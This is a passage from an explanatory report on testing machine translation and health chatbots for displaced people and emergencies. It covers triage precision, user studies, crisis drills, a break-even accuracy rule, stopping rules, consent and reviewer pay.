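The team replayed 781 real questions through MATRI, and the results don't fit the calculation well. At the test's false-alarm rate, about 100 of the questions should have triggered false alarms, but only 17 triggered any prepared reply. Four of those replies were emergency warnings, and experts judged all four correct.

The two counts may not cover the same safety checks. The 450-message test counts warnings from either the check before the language model writes its answer or the one after. For the real questions, Jha and colleagues refer to every query that triggered a prepared reply, but add that "most queries are not triaged", which could mean that they counted only the earlier check. That check produced 103 of the 263 warnings in the test. If it also produced the same share of the false alarms, it would have raised about 40 false alarms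 on the real questions, still ten times the total number of warnings counted there.

MATRI's partners built every test profile from symptoms and a stage of pregnancy, but a real message may mention no symptoms, such as a question about which foods contain iron. The harmless test messages were therefore probably harder to classify than harmless real ones. If so, precision in real use might be much higher than 22%.

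If 4% of the real questions had been emergencies, there would have been about 31, and a system with 88.5% recall would have caught about 27. Either emergencies were much rarer than 4%, or MATRI missed most of them. The experts reviewed the 17 prepared replies but not all the questions that got ordinary answers, so their review can't show which explanation is right.

A nurse could narrow this down by reading 200 random messages without seeing the chatbot's labels. If eight were emergencies, the true share would probably be between 2% and 8%, and the formula would put precision between 12% and 37%. But the formula only corrects for the share of emergencies. If real messages are easier or harder to classify than the test messages, evaluators also have to measure the error rates again.

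### When people use the system

Most tests score a model's answers to complete, well-written questions. In real use, a person has to decide what to mention, understand the reply and act on it.

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study with ten medical scenarios and 1,298 members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that language models on their own identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) adds that these participants were no better than a control group at choosing the right kind of care, and worse at identifying relevant conditions. Participants and models gave each other incomplete information, and participants had difficulty using the models' suggestions.

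The test of the models alone mispredicted the score by 60 points. It also couldn't have revealed these failures, which arose in conversations it didn't include. But the participants were acting out written scenarios, and someone with real chest pain may describe it better or worse than someone reading about it, so 60 points is a poor estimate of the gap in a real service.

#### Is the person or the conversation to blame?

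Some of the loss occurs even without a human user. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had language models play the doctor and question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. The models correctly diagnosed about 27% of 60 difficult cases, compared with 48% for resident physicians using the same simulated patient. The study also found that most of the models' accuracy on exam-style questions came from exploiting the answer options, which chatbot users don't supply.

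Changing the format can also raise a score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partially replicates a different study, in which a consumer health chatbot underrated the urgency of some cases. Five models averaged 63.6% when they had to answer in the style of an exam, and 70.1% when the same cases were written like messages from patients. Exam conditions made the models look too good in one study and too bad in the other, so an agency can't just subtract a fixed number of points from every test score.

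*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that most tests begin too late, after somebody has already turned a vague worry into a question that a doctor could answer. It proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, handles urgency sensibly when information is missing, and leaves a record that a clinician can use to take over. These checks matter particularly for aid chatbots, because a frightened person writing in a second language or an unfamiliar script is likely to leave more out.

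#### Does expertise help?

Medical training doesn't guarantee that someone will benefit from using a language model. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues (also summarised in *Exploring patient trust*), those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with only conventional resources, although the model did well alone. In the Nigerian and Kenyan clinic studies, notes improved more than patients' care or health did.

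But a model's help does sometimes improve people's decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 pairs of decisions. The researchers didn't tell them that the model's answers and citations were wrong on some of the questions. The model's help made the physicians more accurate, but it also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. Both findings matter equally to an agency whose staff approve a chatbot's drafts, and testing the chatbot alone can't reveal either.

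### Why is it hard to compare tests with real emergencies?

None of these studies took place in a disaster. MaTIAS carried routine notices, MATRI's pilot is part of an everyday health service, and Bean's participants weren't ill. Microsoft's Haitian Creole system went into use during an emergency, but Lewis gives no score for the released version, so there is no test result to compare with how well it served people in January 2010.

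Directly comparing a system's test results with its performance in an emergency requires the same version of the system in both. An agency may test a chatbot in March and face an earthquake in September, after the provider has updated it several times. The comparison also requires speakers of the language to judge the messages during the emergency, when they have more urgent work. Withholding a warning system from half of a flooded district to create a control group would be hard to defend if staff believed the system worked.

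Even a well-run study would cover only one emergency. Ten thousand messages from one earthquake can give a precise estimate for that earthquake and still be a poor guide to a cholera outbreak in another country. To learn how well tests predict results in general, researchers would need to study many emergencies, with testing done before each one.

Selection also makes the results harder to interpret. Agencies mostly deploy the systems that did best in testing, so there are no field results for the worst ones. The winner's test score is also likely to be too high. If ten systems each have a true accuracy of 85%, and the agency tests each on a different set of 50 messages, the best result will be about 92% on average. When the winner then scores 85% in the emergency, the crisis will seem to have made it worse, even though its test score was high only by chance.

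A comparison after the event would avoid some of these difficulties. If an agency keeps a random sample of messages and the replies it sent, speakers can label them months later, when they have time. If the model is open-weight, its exact version stays available, so researchers could also rerun it on both the old test and the emergency messages. WMT's 2011 task showed that real messages from Haiti could be turned into a shared test, though it took fourteen months. Researchers could then compare scores, rankings and failures in the text, but they couldn't learn what people did after reading a reply. The messages also need careful handling because they may contain names, illnesses and locations.

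### What a cheap test can rule out

The evidence on prediction is weak, but it supports testing before release because a bad result is more informative than a good one. If a Tigrinya speaker reads 20 translated notices and finds that 12 have lost their meaning, the true share of bad notices is very likely above a third. This check takes less than an hour. An emergency brings hurried writing, unfamiliar place names and new topics, which are unlikely to improve the translations.

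Even if the reviewer finds no errors in the 20 notices, up to 14% of such notices could still be wrong, and the emergency can cause errors that no one has thought to test for. The reviewer may therefore find enough errors in an hour to reject the system, but needs longer to approve it.

A bad result is not always final, as Somali and Persian show. Before dropping a language, an agency should have a second person read the notices and separate the clumsy ones from those that would mislead someone. It should also repeat the test when a new version comes out. De Wilde and colleagues mention work on whether large language models could do better in the languages where ModernMT does poorly, but the results so far are mixed.

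Testing also shows where to spend money on human translation. The 200 messages in the MaTIAS inventory total 6,711 words in English, roughly three days' work for a translator in each language. An agency that knows its Tigrinya output is unusable could have a translator prepare "Do not drink the tap water" and other likely warnings in advance, with blanks for the building and the date. These warnings would cover the emergencies the agency can foresee and leave interpreters free for the others.

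### Making tests more predictive

#### Real messages

Test messages should come from the people who will write the real ones, in the language they will use. Translations of sentences from Fedasil's website scored higher from English than from Dutch or French, and the later test of 14 languages started from English versions of the messages. Staff in Flanders and Wallonia may well write in Dutch or French, so a test that starts from English could overstate the quality of the translations residents get.

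Test messages for chatbots should be as vague as real ones. Mittal and colleagues simulated Indian users who could describe their medicines only by colour and shape, or who gave a partial, misspelled version of Dolo, a local name for paracetamol. Some used *jee-ghabrana*, which literally means nausea but is also used for feeling unwell in general. A model that takes the word literally could put a patient in the wrong group. Mittal and colleagues also cite research showing that simulated users are unrealistically cooperative unless they are instructed to resist, so a simulation with default settings will tend to overstate how well a chatbot performs.

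Messages chosen for variety, like those on MaTIAS's list, are useful for finding failures, but their proportions don't match real traffic. To predict the score on real traffic, an agency needs to know how common each kind of message is and weight the results to match. It can then recalculate the score for a crisis, when notices about water and evacuation might make up half the traffic instead of 2%.

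#### Local reviewers

An expert can approve a translation that residents find stiff or hard to follow, which may be why the 2025 test didn't flag Pashto. People who talk to the intended readers every day are better placed to notice such problems. For *Lost in AI mistranslation*, Respond Crisis Translation had 12 linguists with experience of crisis work review three language models on questions that refugees ask, in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. These reviewers know what an asylum interview is like and which mistakes can cause an application to fail. The organisation openly criticises unsupervised machine translation, so an evaluator who borrows this approach might hide from reviewers which texts came from a machine.

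Residents can test a translation by reading the notice and saying what they would do next. If the notice reads "Collect clean water from the school before six" and three of ten residents say they would go to the school the next morning, the translation has failed, even if an expert approves of the grammar.

#### Crisis drills

In a *crisis drill*, staff and residents use the real system in a made-up emergency. The simulated earthquake in Colombia, where a volunteer noticed the software translating the names of neighbourhoods, shows the sort of failure that a drill can expose. For a water contamination drill at a reception centre, an agency could:

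1. Record the system's version and write down its predictions, for example that 90% of Somali notices will be right, that Tigrinya will be unusable and that room numbers will cause the most errors.
2. Tell staff about the contamination at an awkward time, such as a Friday evening, and let them write the notices themselves.
3. Have residents read the notices on their own phones and show where they would go for water.
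4. Move the water point halfway through, and cut the internet connection for twenty minutes.
5. Have speakers of each language review all the notices afterwards, and compare the results with the predictions.

Every notice also needs a label saying it is an exercise. A person should translate that label, because if the system drops the word "exercise", the drill could cause panic.

The drill measures every step from the laboratory result to the resident. Suppose the system translates 90% of the notices correctly, 70% of residents read their notice in time, and 90% of those who read a correct notice understand what to do. If these rates are independent, only 57% of residents read a correct notice in time and understand it. A translation test would have predicted 90%. A better translation system could raise the result to 63% at most, so knocking on doors would help more.

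People in a drill know that nothing is wrong, so they may be calmer or less attentive than in a real emergency. Those who volunteer may read better than those who stay in their rooms. If 20 Somali speakers take part and 15 go to the right place, the true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 89%. A drill about water is also little evidence of how a chatbot would answer questions about cholera.

A drill before deployment gives the agency a dated prediction of how the system will perform in an emergency and a record of which version it tested. If the drill rehearsed a warning about contaminated tap water and the contamination happens six months later, staff can save the notices they send, have speakers of the language review them once the danger has passed, and compare the errors with those from the drill.

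## When is a system good enough to use?

A system is good enough if people are better off with it than with what they would otherwise get. A score alone isn't enough to judge this, because the alternative might be an interpreter who arrives in an hour, a notice in a second language, or nothing. Passing the BLEU and chrF++ usability rule suggests only that a translation is readable. People also disagree about how much proof to require and who should decide which errors are tolerable.

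### The break-even rule

Suppose a system gets a share p of its messages right. Each right message brings a benefit B and each wrong one does harm H, both compared with the alternative. The average gain per message is pB − (1 − p)H, which is above zero only when:

p > H / (B + H)

If a wrong message does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system has to be right more than 80% of the time to do more good than harm.

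Take a notice that tells families where to collect water. Give a family 100 points if it learns the right place in time, 0 if it learns nothing, and −50 if it walks to the wrong place. B and H then depend on the alternative:

| Alternative | Its value | B | H | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| A notice in English, which 60% of families can read | 60 | 40 | 110 | 73% |
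| An interpreter's version, an hour later | 90 | 10 | 140 | 93% |

A tool that is right 80% of the time would be worth using in the first two cases but not in the third.

A system usually needs to be more accurate to translate dosage instructions. A mistranslated dose of children's paracetamol could put a child in hospital, while a correct translation may save only a few hours of waiting for a nurse and a telephone interpreter. If the harm is 50 times the benefit, the system must be right more than 98% of the time. To show this, experts would have to review about 150 instructions without finding an error.

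When no nurse is available, a less accurate system can be good enough to use. A parent who can't read the instructions for mixing rehydration salts may not give them to a child with severe diarrhoea, and the child could die. If a right instruction does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the system only has to be right more than half the time. But a drawing of the packet and the right amount of water might work better than a translation, so staff should look for other options before they accept accuracy that low.

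### Where the rule fails

A tool can pass the rule on average while failing it badly in one language. Suppose 900 residents read Arabic and 100 read Tigrinya, and the tool translates 95% of Arabic notices correctly but only 30% of Tigrinya ones. Overall, 88.5% of readers get a correct notice, well above the 73% needed when the alternative is English. By the table's points, the average Arabic reader gains 32.5 points per notice and the average Tigrinya reader loses 65. Applying the rule to each language separately would keep the tool for Arabic and switch it off for Tigrinya.

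The decision is harder when an agency can't separate the people who are harmed from those who benefit. A chatbot might help 990 women find a clinic and expose ten others to violent husbands who read their phones. The total could be positive under any reasonable choice of points, but the ten women never agreed to be put at risk for the others' benefit. The formula adds up gains and losses but doesn't account for whether the trade is fair.

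Adopting a tool can also change the alternative to it. If an agency cuts its interpreters after buying a translation system, the system will later seem better than having no translation, even though the interpreters it replaced were better. *Trying to square the circle* (Devidal, 2024), an account of the AI policy of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that agencies tend to count the short-term savings. They should also count staff training, outside experts and the cost of being tied to one supplier.

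*Enabling access or automating empathy?* (Spencer and Masboungi, 2025) cites a British firm's estimate that evaluating a chatbot could cost about $170,000 for the first six weeks. At $30 an hour, that would pay for more than 5,600 hours of interpreting. An agency with a fixed budget should compare the chatbot with what the same money could buy, as well as with what people have now.

### Deploy early or wait for evidence?

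The argument for early use is that needs far exceed staff. Annan (2026) writes in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* that almost 260 million people need assistance, while aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024. Annan leads research at the International Rescue Committee, which runs Signpost. She wants agencies to be among AI's strongest advocates, but also says that people in crisis "should never be anyone's test case".

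She gives Signpost's human review as an example of a safeguard. The assistant's pass rate rose from 52% to 77% in testing, which was still too low for it to work alone. The most sensitive questions never reached the model.

Human review does lower the bar. If reviewers catch a share c of the wrong messages, and people then get the alternative instead, the rule becomes:

p > (1 − c)H / (B + (1 − c)H)

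If a wrong reply does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, a system without review must be right at least 91% of the time to do more good than harm. A system that is right 77% of the time would be worth using only if reviewers caught at least two-thirds of its errors. The share of errors that Signpost's reviewers catch is unknown, and the Nigerian clinic study is a reason not to assume it is high.

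Staff review also limits how many people the tool can help. If staff work 70% faster, as at Signpost, a team that used to answer 100 people a day can answer 170. If 1,000 people write each day, most still get no answer. To reach them, the system would have to reply without review, and the evidence from supervised use doesn't show that this would be safe.

The ICRC is more cautious. According to Devidal, its policy is to use AI only when it can make a tangible positive difference to affected people or to the ICRC's work for them, and only when effective safeguards are in place. Staehelin (2025), in *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, adds that humans must stay in control of decisions that affect people's lives. The ICRC does use AI to help identify missing people from photographs of documents.

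Spencer and Masboungi argue that mental-health chatbots for survivors of gender-based violence shouldn't be used in wars and humanitarian emergencies for now, because the benefits don't yet outweigh the risks. When one of them posed as a survivor and disclosed violence, a chatbot repeatedly replied that its servers seemed to be down. All five chatbots they reviewed carried a warning that they weren't meant for crises, but such warnings may not work. Chayn, an organisation run by survivors and their allies, retired an information chatbot in 2020 after its logs showed that people were using it as a crisis service.

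Supporters of such chatbots reply that most people have no therapist, so the choice is between a chatbot and nothing. Spencer and Masboungi take this seriously, but point out that the women with the fewest services often have no private phone or can't read well enough to use one. They recommend chatbots only where human services also exist. This excludes the places where a working chatbot would help most, but nobody there could take over when it failed. They also accept that missing evidence alone is not a reason to reject a tool. Their conclusion doesn't cover translated water notices.

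A ban may not stop staff from using AI. Vinck (2026), in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, argues that telling staff under pressure to give up useful tools, without offering a safe alternative, "is not a governance policy". They may use whichever commercial product is easiest to get. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, offers some evidence of this from American emergency management, reporting that most agencies don't let employees use generative AI but that experts think its use is already widespread. After a hurricane in October 2026, a county official in Alabama published an inaccurate AI-generated graphic of where high winds might hit.

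Bittle also notes that officials often write alerts in jargon or leave out necessary information. An evaluator should therefore measure the errors in human messages too, instead of assuming they are perfect.

Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Suppose the break-even share is 85% and experts accept 45 of 50 messages. The score of 90% is above break-even, but its confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%. Someone who thinks delay costs lives might go ahead, while someone who puts "do no harm" first would want the whole interval above 85%. It would be just above 85% if experts accepted 180 of 200 messages. Going ahead on the smaller sample seems reasonable for routine notices if staff keep checking, but not for messages about doses.

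### Who decides which errors matter?

Others would let the people affected make much of this decision. McElhinney, who heads CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication in crises, argues in *Community-in-the-loop* that a "human in the loop" could just be a technical adviser at headquarters. She wants affected communities to help design and oversee these systems, including by setting red lines.

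CDAC Network and its partners turned this into SAFE AI, a set of standards funded by the British government. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page (August 2026) describes a version with three levels of risk. The highest level covers systems that directly affect people's access to assistance, protection or information, and requires community co-design and continued monitoring. A chatbot for asylum seekers would clearly belong there. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) also gives communities the authority to require a pause or a stop, and treats a decision not to use AI as a legitimate result. Spencer co-wrote the guidance, so the camps overlap.

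One objection is that consultation may change very little. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that workshops are not enough if outsiders still choose the model and decide how much risk is acceptable. In December 2024, CDAC Network and a partner tried involving refugees in AI design in Kakuma, Kenya. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* reports critical gaps between theory and practice in that work.

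People within a community also disagree, and those at a workshop may not be the ones the system harms. Residents can't easily judge errors they can't see, as the positive feedback on Belgium's notices showed.

To apply the break-even rule, language experts can estimate p, while residents decide how B and H compare. An agency could ask residents, "How many correct notices would make up for one that sent you to the wrong place?" An answer of 4 means the tool must be right at least 80% of the time. A young man might say 2, which requires 67%, while a woman who walks with a stick might say 20, which requires 95%. Averaging their answers would set the threshold too low for the woman, who has the most to lose, so the agency could use the tool for most people and send someone to tell her in person.

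The Red Cross and Red Crescent have moved towards similar language, though not steadily. ICRC and IFRC's *Humanitarian accountability of technology* (2025), an outline for a resolution, proposed that organisations continuously assess whether a technology's negative effects outweigh its positive ones, and involve affected people in that assessment. The fuller draft, ICRC and IFRC's *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (2026), keeps the commitments to evaluate outcomes and consult affected people, but drops the explicit comparison of harm with benefit. It was still a draft in late October 2026.

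### Safeguards that change what the system may do

The simplest safeguard is to allow the system only the tasks it does well in each language. A reception centre might start with rules like these:

| Task | Somali | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a routine note from a resident | Machine translation | Machine translation, with an interpreter if anything is unclear |
| Sending a notice about repairs | Machine translation, with the original attached | Approved template or interpreter |
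| Sending a safety warning | Approved template | Approved template |
| Explaining a dose or legal deadline | Interpreter | Interpreter |

An *approved template* is a message with blanks, prepared in advance by a translator and checked by another speaker. Staff should fill the blanks from a list, because free text reintroduces the risk of mistranslation. Even times can be mistranslated. Swahili speakers traditionally count the hours from dawn, so *saa moja*, literally "hour one", is 7 a.m. If a template turns "1 p.m." into *saa moja*, people could go for water six hours early. The reviewer should check some completed messages as well as the blank template.

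*Handover* means passing a conversation to a person. The system should hand over when someone asks for a person, mentions danger or raises a topic on a fixed list. This works only if enough people are available to take over. If 12% of 1,000 daily messages need a person, and an interpreter can handle 40 a day, the agency needs three interpreters. With only one, the queue grows by 80 messages a day.

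Spencer and Masboungi warn that survivors may give up when one service refers them to another, so it is better for a person to join the chat than for the chatbot to give out a hotline number. The ICRC's policy calls for an accessible alternative for anyone who can't or doesn't want to use AI.

*Stopping rules* state in advance what will make the agency restrict or switch off the system. Without them, managers have to decide when demand is highest and they have already spent the money. For example:

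| If this happens | The agency does this |
|---|---|
| A speaker confirms a dangerous error | Stops that topic in that language the same day and sends a correction to everyone who got the message |
| Estimated accuracy falls below the break-even share | Has a person approve every message |
| The provider changes the model | Reruns its fixed test before allowing high-risk tasks again |
| Residents' representatives ask for a pause | Pauses the service and reviews the problem with them |

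The rules should name someone who can stop the service without waiting for headquarters, and specify what will replace it and what evidence would allow a restart. Some of these rules need the supplier's cooperation. *SAFE AI Framework*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, therefore recommends contracts that require notice of model changes and give the agency the right to audit the system and to end the contract.

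Staff also have to know the rules exist. Nesta's *How to manage AI risks* reports that 57% of humanitarians either have no guidance on responsible AI or aren't aware of any.

### Testing on displaced people

#### Consent and data

People can't freely consent to a test if they think they will lose help if they refuse. Tech Policy Press' *The democratic deficit in AI humanitarian systems* reports that many refugees in Uganda's Bidi Bidi settlement felt compelled to give biometric data to the World Food Programme's registration system in order to receive food. A chatbot test could create the same pressure if the chatbot is the only way to book an appointment. An agency can reduce this pressure by offering the same help from a person and by choosing someone with no power over rooms or benefits to ask for consent.

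Emergencies justify some shortcuts. *Basic principles of data protection*, a chapter of an ICRC handbook, explains that agencies needn't inform everyone about data collection beforehand if doing so would seriously delay aid. That could cover putting a woman's message about heavy bleeding through a translation tool. Keeping her message for next year's test set is much harder to justify, since she can get help without the agency doing that. The agency should ask her permission to keep it separately, once she is safe, and accept a refusal.

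Promises of confidentiality also need checking. The Kenya Red Cross advertised its ChatCare chatbot as confidential, but Spencer and Masboungi found that its terms told users not to share sensitive information and didn't guarantee complete security. In some countries, service providers must report rape to the police, so a survivor's stored conversation could lead to a report they didn't want.

Removing names may not be enough to hide people's identities in a small language community. If only 40 people in a camp speak a language, a message about twins born on Tuesday identifies the mother. Evaluators can change such details before reviewers see the message, provided the change doesn't remove the difficulty they want to test. They should also set a date for deleting the originals and check whether the model's provider keeps the data they send.

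#### Pay for reviewers

*SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* recommends paying community participants for their time and expertise, and calls reliance on unpaid work "participation washing". Paying eight reviewers $30 an hour for eight hours each would cost $1,920, about 1% of the $170,000 quoted for six weeks of commercial testing. Where the law restricts refugees' employment, as it does for Rohingya in Bangladesh, the agency should find out what payment is legal before it designs the test.

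Reviewers should be paid the same whether they approve or reject a message, and their pay shouldn't depend on speed. They may have to read about violence they have experienced, so they need to be able to skip messages without losing money. In a small camp they may know the person who wrote a message, which is another reason to change identifying details.

#### Who sees the results?

Agencies and suppliers usually see test results first, and both may have reasons not to disclose bad ones. The 2025 Red Cross outline suggested public reporting "when relevant". The 2026 draft instead encourages sharing lessons, particularly when a technology fails or puts people at risk. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* recommends that agencies publish evaluation results and share them with affected communities. But *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes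 independent audits only as a planned second phase, so for now agencies mostly apply the standards to themselves.

Residents need the results in a form they can use. A Tigrinya speaker won't learn much from a BLEU score in an English report. A short notice or voice message, translated by a person, could explain that a computer translates some of the centre's notices and that reviewers found mistakes in seven out of ten of the Tigrinya ones. It could also tell residents whom to ask before acting on a computer-translated notice.
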